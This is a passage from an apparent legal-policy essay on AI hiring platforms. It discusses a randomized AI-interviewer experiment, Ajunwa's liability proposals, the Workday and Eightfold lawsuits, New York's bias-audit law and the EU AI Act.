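Jabarian and Henkel's experiment is the strongest evidence against the claim that platforms benefit "the employer alone". Between March and June 2025, PSG randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. That is 12 percent more, or about one extra offer for every hundred applicants. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. These figures count everyone assigned to each group, including people who hung up on the AI. The 2026 revision of the paper reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

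The gains seem to come from more consistent interviews. The AI covered more of the firm's topics on average and drew out more of the kind of conversation that predicted offers in human interviews. Recruiters then scored those interviews higher, mostly by raising applicants from low to medium, and put more weight on the language test. In a survey, 48 percent of recruiters had predicted that applicants interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13 percent had predicted the opposite.

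Applicants did not seem to mind the AI interview. In the group that could choose, 78 percent took it. The choice was not entirely neutral, because applicants who did not decide in time got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. In a separate survey, which only 14 percent of those invited completed, 3.30 percent of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 percent of those interviewed by a human.

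The AI interviews caused problems for both applicants and recruiters. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of the calls had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Longer interviews may put off many more people. In an experiment in *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of invited applicants finished an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes. Unlike an employer who loses a few candidates from a large pool, each applicant who did not finish may have lost a chance at a job.

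Two features of the Philippine setting limit how far the experiment's results apply to hiring software in general. PSG's clients needed a steady supply of workers, so its recruiters hired almost anyone who met a certain standard. An offer to one applicant did not have to mean a rejection for another, as it would if fifty people were competing for a single vacancy. The AI also only asked the questions and did not score or reject anyone, whereas Ajunwa mainly objects to software that rejects applicants before a person looks at them. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, and states that the firm had no role in the analysis.

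In Ajunwa's defense, applicants gained here because the firm wanted to hire more people who would stay. The firm wrote the questions, chose the threshold and decided who could pick their interviewer. If its interests changed, it could change all of these without asking applicants. So it is wrong to say that a hiring platform can benefit "the employer alone", but everything in the experiment is consistent with Ajunwa's narrower claim that the employer's side, not the applicant, controls the platform.

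## Who is legally responsible for a platform's decisions

When hiring software screens out an applicant, the employer has usually chosen the criteria and the vendor has designed how the software applies them. US discrimination law mostly holds the employer responsible. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, covers employers, employment agencies and unions, but does not mention software companies. In her 2020 article, Ajunwa calls it an open question whether the employer or the vendor should be responsible for a biased result. She proposes one remedy against the vendor, one against the employer, and one that could apply to both.

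### A duty of loyalty for platforms

Ajunwa starts her account of the platform maker's responsibility with the "information fiduciary", an idea popularized by the legal scholar Jack Balkin. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or a trustee, who must act in another person's interests. Balkin argues that companies that collect data from people who depend on them should have a duty not to use that data against them. In hiring, the duty would cover work histories, test answers and recorded interviews.

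Two other legal scholars, Lina Khan and David Pozen, criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They doubted that such a duty could restrain companies whose profits depend on watching their users, and they feared it would weaken the case for stronger regulation. They also noted that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of its users.

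Ajunwa replies that the idea is useful for hiring platforms, as one check among several, even if it does not work for every platform. She drops Balkin's comparison with doctors, because a platform that dictates terms to applicants is hardly taking care of them. She still concludes that hiring platforms should count as fiduciaries, because they act as brokers between applicants and employers.

That conclusion does not follow. A real estate agent who represents the seller must deal honestly with buyers but owes them no loyalty. Ajunwa's own account of the platform as a two-faced broker adds to the problem, since a platform that works for the employer would have a conflict of interest from the start if it also owed loyalty to applicants. Applicants also compete with one another. If fifty people want one job, a platform cannot rank them and serve the interests of all fifty, because even an accurate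 low score hurts the person who gets it.

A platform could still owe applicants a weaker duty than loyalty, such as keeping their data accurate, using it only for the jobs they applied for, and asking before sharing it. Ajunwa cites the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who thinks the best version of the fiduciary idea would be rules about when platforms can use and share people's data. She also writes of a "duty of care", which fits hiring better than loyalty does because a platform can be careful with applicants' data without taking their side.

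### Shifting the burden to employers

Ajunwa's proposal for employers addresses the difficulty of proving discrimination. Title VII gives a rejected applicant two kinds of claim. A disparate treatment claim requires proof that the employer meant to discriminate, and Ajunwa thinks employers are now too sophisticated to leave much evidence of that. A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent, but the applicant must show that a particular practice harms a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary to the business, and the applicant can answer that a less harmful practice would have worked. Applicants often fail to show the harm because the employer and its vendor hold the data on the other applicants.

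Ajunwa would add a third claim, "discrimination per se". She models it on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself. Her example is an 1889 Minnesota case in which a drugstore clerk sold a poison without the warning label that state law required, and the customer took it and died. The court did not have to decide what a careful clerk would have done, because the statute already set the standard.

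Under Ajunwa's proposal, an applicant would identify a practice bad enough to count as discrimination in itself, such as using software that relies on a stand-in for race. The employer would then have to prove that the practice does not discriminate. Ajunwa would let the courts decide which practices qualify, as they have with other new doctrines, and stresses that the employer could still win.

The proposal depends on a further duty to audit. In *An Auditing Imperative*, Ajunwa argues that an employer's duty not to discriminate requires it to audit its hiring software regularly, both internally and externally, and to keep the records that auditors need. Employers that submitted to outside audits could display a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark". If the law required audits and an employer willfully failed to audit and correct its software, a court could presume that the employer intended to discriminate.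 That presumption could be expensive for the employer, because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

Failing to check for discrimination is very different from intending it. Ajunwa builds here on the legal scholar Stephanie Bornstein, who argues that an employer is reckless if it knows its managers may be biased and does nothing about it. Bornstein sees hiring algorithms as one tool such an employer could use to address that bias. Ajunwa applies similar reasoning to employers that adopt the algorithms and never test them.

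Ajunwa also argues that an employer with its own custom system is the only party able to find the bias in it. This argument is persuasive for systems built in-house but less so for purchased software, which the vendor may understand far better than the employer does. Even then, the employer can ask the vendor for results on its own applicants. On cost, Ajunwa answers that employers save money by automating and would have to supervise human recruiters anyway.

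### Workday and the meaning of "agent"

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main US test of whether a vendor can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that employers had rejected him every time. He did not sue the employers, so his lawyers had to argue that laws written mainly for employers also covered Workday. They offered two theories.

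The first theory was that Workday is an employment agency, which Title VII defines as a business that regularly procures workers for employers or jobs for workers. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, rejected this theory in July 2024 because Mobley had alleged that Workday screened people who had already applied, not that it found them for employers.

Lin allowed the case to continue on the second theory, that Workday is the employers' agent. Title VII's definition of an employer includes its agents, and Lin reasoned that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others. One of his rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet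 program, whose maker does not become an agent when an employer uses the program to filter a list.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and allowed those based on disparate impact to proceed. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Lin did not find that Workday's software had rejected anyone unlawfully.

Ajunwa's account of whom platforms serve fits the agent theory better than it fits her fiduciary proposal. Agents normally owe loyalty to whoever they act for, which here means employers. Workday may be liable because it acts for employers. Applicants need only the ordinary right not to face discrimination, which a court can enforce without deciding that Workday owes them loyalty.

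On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. The plaintiffs could then notify other applicants, who could choose to join. More than 15,000 had joined by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the court allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters in the state. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's discrimination law. The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

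On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Its lawyers call it "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny, one of the three disputed features compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two companies built the features and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, whether Workday acted as an agent would depend on the job. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of those who joined the age collective.

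The point about configuration is strong, because one employer may treat a score as a suggestion while another never opens a low-scoring application. The same software could therefore make Workday an agent in one case and not in the other. The lack of evidence is less damaging than it sounds, because applicants cannot see which features an employer has turned on and depend on Workday and its customers for that information.

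Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. Ajunwa proposes audits and record-keeping to address this kind of gap, but the records would help only if they included applicants' ages.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. As of December 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent.

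Private lawsuits like this one matter more now that the federal government has pulled back from disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases low priority. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the federal government argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue over it.

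### Whether applicants can see their files

Ajunwa's third approach treats applicants as consumers. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to regulate companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. Besides debts, a "consumer report" can cover a person's character, reputation or way of living if an employer will use the information in deciding whether to hire them. A company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others is a "consumer reporting agency". It must take reasonable steps to keep its reports accurate, and must show people their files if they ask. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a report must first give that person a copy.

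Ajunwa argues that some hiring platforms already meet these definitions. Monster's terms of use, for example, let it add information from public websites to a job seeker's profile, and employers paid for access to candidates it recommended. A disclaimer would not necessarily protect such a company. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Filiquarian, which sold an app for checking criminal records, even though the company stated that its reports were not for employment screening.

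Ajunwa considers an objection, adapted from the legal scholar Ryan Calo's work on robotics, that a toolmaker should not be held responsible for what its customers do. She replies that hiring vendors choose features that can discriminate and control how each application reaches the employer. She accepts that the act would not punish an employer for discriminating, but it would let applicants find out what the employer had seen, which might give them evidence for a disparate impact claim.

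Two applicants brought a similar argument to court in January 2026. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) alleges that Eightfold, a hiring platform whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, secretly compiles reports on applicants. The software scores each person from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success". The complaint also alleges that the software draws on social media profiles, location data and online activity, and that employers often reject low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications. Applicants cannot see the reports or correct mistakes in them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates or its customers provide.

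Whether the act covers a vendor may depend largely on where the data came from. The plaintiffs cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. Under that guidance, the act could cover a vendor that scores applicants with data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, or that collects people's data to train its scoring algorithm. But the bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, so the plaintiffs will have to rely mainly on the act itself.

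They also quote Eightfold's marketing, which advertises "more than 1.5 billion global data points" and public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. This is good evidence that Eightfold collects data widely, but weaker evidence that it looked up any particular applicant, since a company can train a model on millions of profiles and then score an applicant using only the résumé she submitted.

According to the law firm Holland & Hart, the lawsuit against Workday is about discriminatory outcomes, while the one against Eightfold is about process and transparency. Eightfold could therefore lose even if its scores were fair. A win for the plaintiffs would let applicants check their reports, but a vendor could still give low scores based on correct information.

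Eightfold moved the case to federal court. It was still at the pleading stage on April 29, 2026, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In October, Mills described it as an open test of the theory.

### New York's audit law

New York City requires a limited version of the external audits that Ajunwa recommends. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer cannot use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law imposes these duties on employers and employment agencies, but not on vendors that only supply the software.

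The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. The law requires these figures for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability, so its audits would not have supplied the age data missing from the Workday case. The law also sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the published figures might help someone who sues under another law.

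For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or weigh heavily in it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer whose audit looks bad has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

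Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

An audit can also miss people who give up before they receive a score. The mother in Ajunwa's example never finished the form, so she would not appear in the auditor's figures.

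### How a pooled audit can mislead

Vendors often have one audit done for many clients. The city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that includes other employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose two employers use the same software, and the auditor combines their results:

| | Group 1 advanced | Group 2 advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
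| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 240 of 500 (48%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 0.92 |

At Employer B, members of the second group advance half as often as members of the first. That fails the four-fifths rule, and with 100 applicants in each group, the gap is very unlikely to be chance. But Employer A has four times as many applicants and equal results for both groups, which raises the combined ratio to 0.92. B could publish that ratio and comply with the law.

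Pooling has a legitimate use, because a small employer may need other companies' data to learn anything about the software. If B had only ten applicants from each group and advanced four from one and two from the other, the ratio would still be 0.50 but would mean very little. An auditor could report both the pooled figure and a separate figure for each employer with enough applicants. Pooling hid failures of this kind in the pymetrics records.

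### How the European Union divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act gives the vendor and the employer separate duties for software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, which it classes as "high-risk". The vendor is normally the "provider", which must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the vendor must also assess whether it meets the act's requirements. The employer is the "deployer", which must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell applicants about its use. Rejected applicants can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

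This division makes it harder for a vendor to say that the employer alone is responsible, and the employer cannot leave everything to the vendor. Neither has to comply until December 2, 2027, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for hiring systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

An employer can also become a provider under the act if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. If only the name has changed, a contract can divide the duties differently. In Europe, an arrangement like the form Equifax built for Target could raise the question of whether the employer is a provider.

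European data protection law may already cover some vendors. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it to decide whether to deal with someone. The case was about a loan, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose scores largely determine which applicants an employer considers.
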